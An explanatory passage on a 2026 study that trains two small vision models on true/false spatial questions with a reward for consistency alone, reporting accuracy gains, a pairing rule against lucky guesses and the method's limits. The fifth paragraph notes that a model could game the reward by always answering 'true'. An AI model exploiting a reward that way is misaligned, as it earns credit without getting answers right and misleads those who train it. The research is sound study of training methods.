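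### Training on consistency alone

Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026) found in *The Art of Interrogation* that rewarding consistency can greatly improve accuracy, even though consistency is only weakly tied to truth. They trained two small vision models on true/false questions about pictures, such as whether one object is to the left of another or closer to the camera.

The researchers made a second version of each question by changing the picture or the wording. Mirroring the picture reverses left and right, and swapping the two objects in the question reverses the answer again, while cropping the picture leaves the answer unchanged. They therefore knew whether the two answers should match or differ without knowing which was correct. They rewarded the model only for consistency and for using the required format.

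On indoor scenes, rewarding consistency raised the larger model's accuracy from 63.4% to 76.8%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it to 79.6%, so the consistency reward achieved more than four fifths of that gain. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 58.2% to 74.1% with the consistency reward and to 76.4% with the correct-answer reward. Training on one type of question also improved accuracy on the other three, by 9.2 percentage points on average.

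Rewarding consistency risks rewarding lucky guesses, because two random answers are consistent half the time. Uscidda and colleagues reduced this problem by sampling eight answers to each version of a question and pairing them one to one so that as few pairs as possible were consistent. Suppose the two versions should have opposite answers, and the model answers "true" five times out of eight to one version and four times out of eight to the other. This method produces four pairs in which both answers are "true" and three in which both are "false". Only the remaining pair has different answers, so one pair in eight earns a reward.

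If the model says true S times to one version and S′ times to the other, the rewarded share for an opposite pair with K answers per version is |S − S′|/K. For a fair coin, this share averages about 1/√(πK), which is 20% when K is 8 and shrinks as K grows. Under random matching, the coin's average is 50% for any K. A model that always answers correctly gets the full reward under either rule. A model that is right 80% of the time on both versions gets about 60%, compared with 68% under random matching.

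The rule does not prevent a model from scoring well by always answering "true". The random changes produced opposite and equivalent pairs about equally often, so such a model would score 50% on average, more than one that guesses at random. The matching rule also explains only a small part of the improvement, since random matching still raised accuracy to 74.7%.

The training probably worked because the models already tended to answer correctly. The larger model was often unsure, but it got 63.4% of true/false questions right. Training it to answer consistently would mostly make it consistently right, so it would come to know facts it had been guessing. The answers were also visible in the pictures, so the model could find them by making better use of what it was shown.

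Neither condition holds for a fact that a model learned incorrectly or never learned. Reversing all of a model's answers does not change its inconsistency rate on opposite and equivalent pairs, so a model that consistently mistook left for right would receive the full reward, and the reward would not correct the error.
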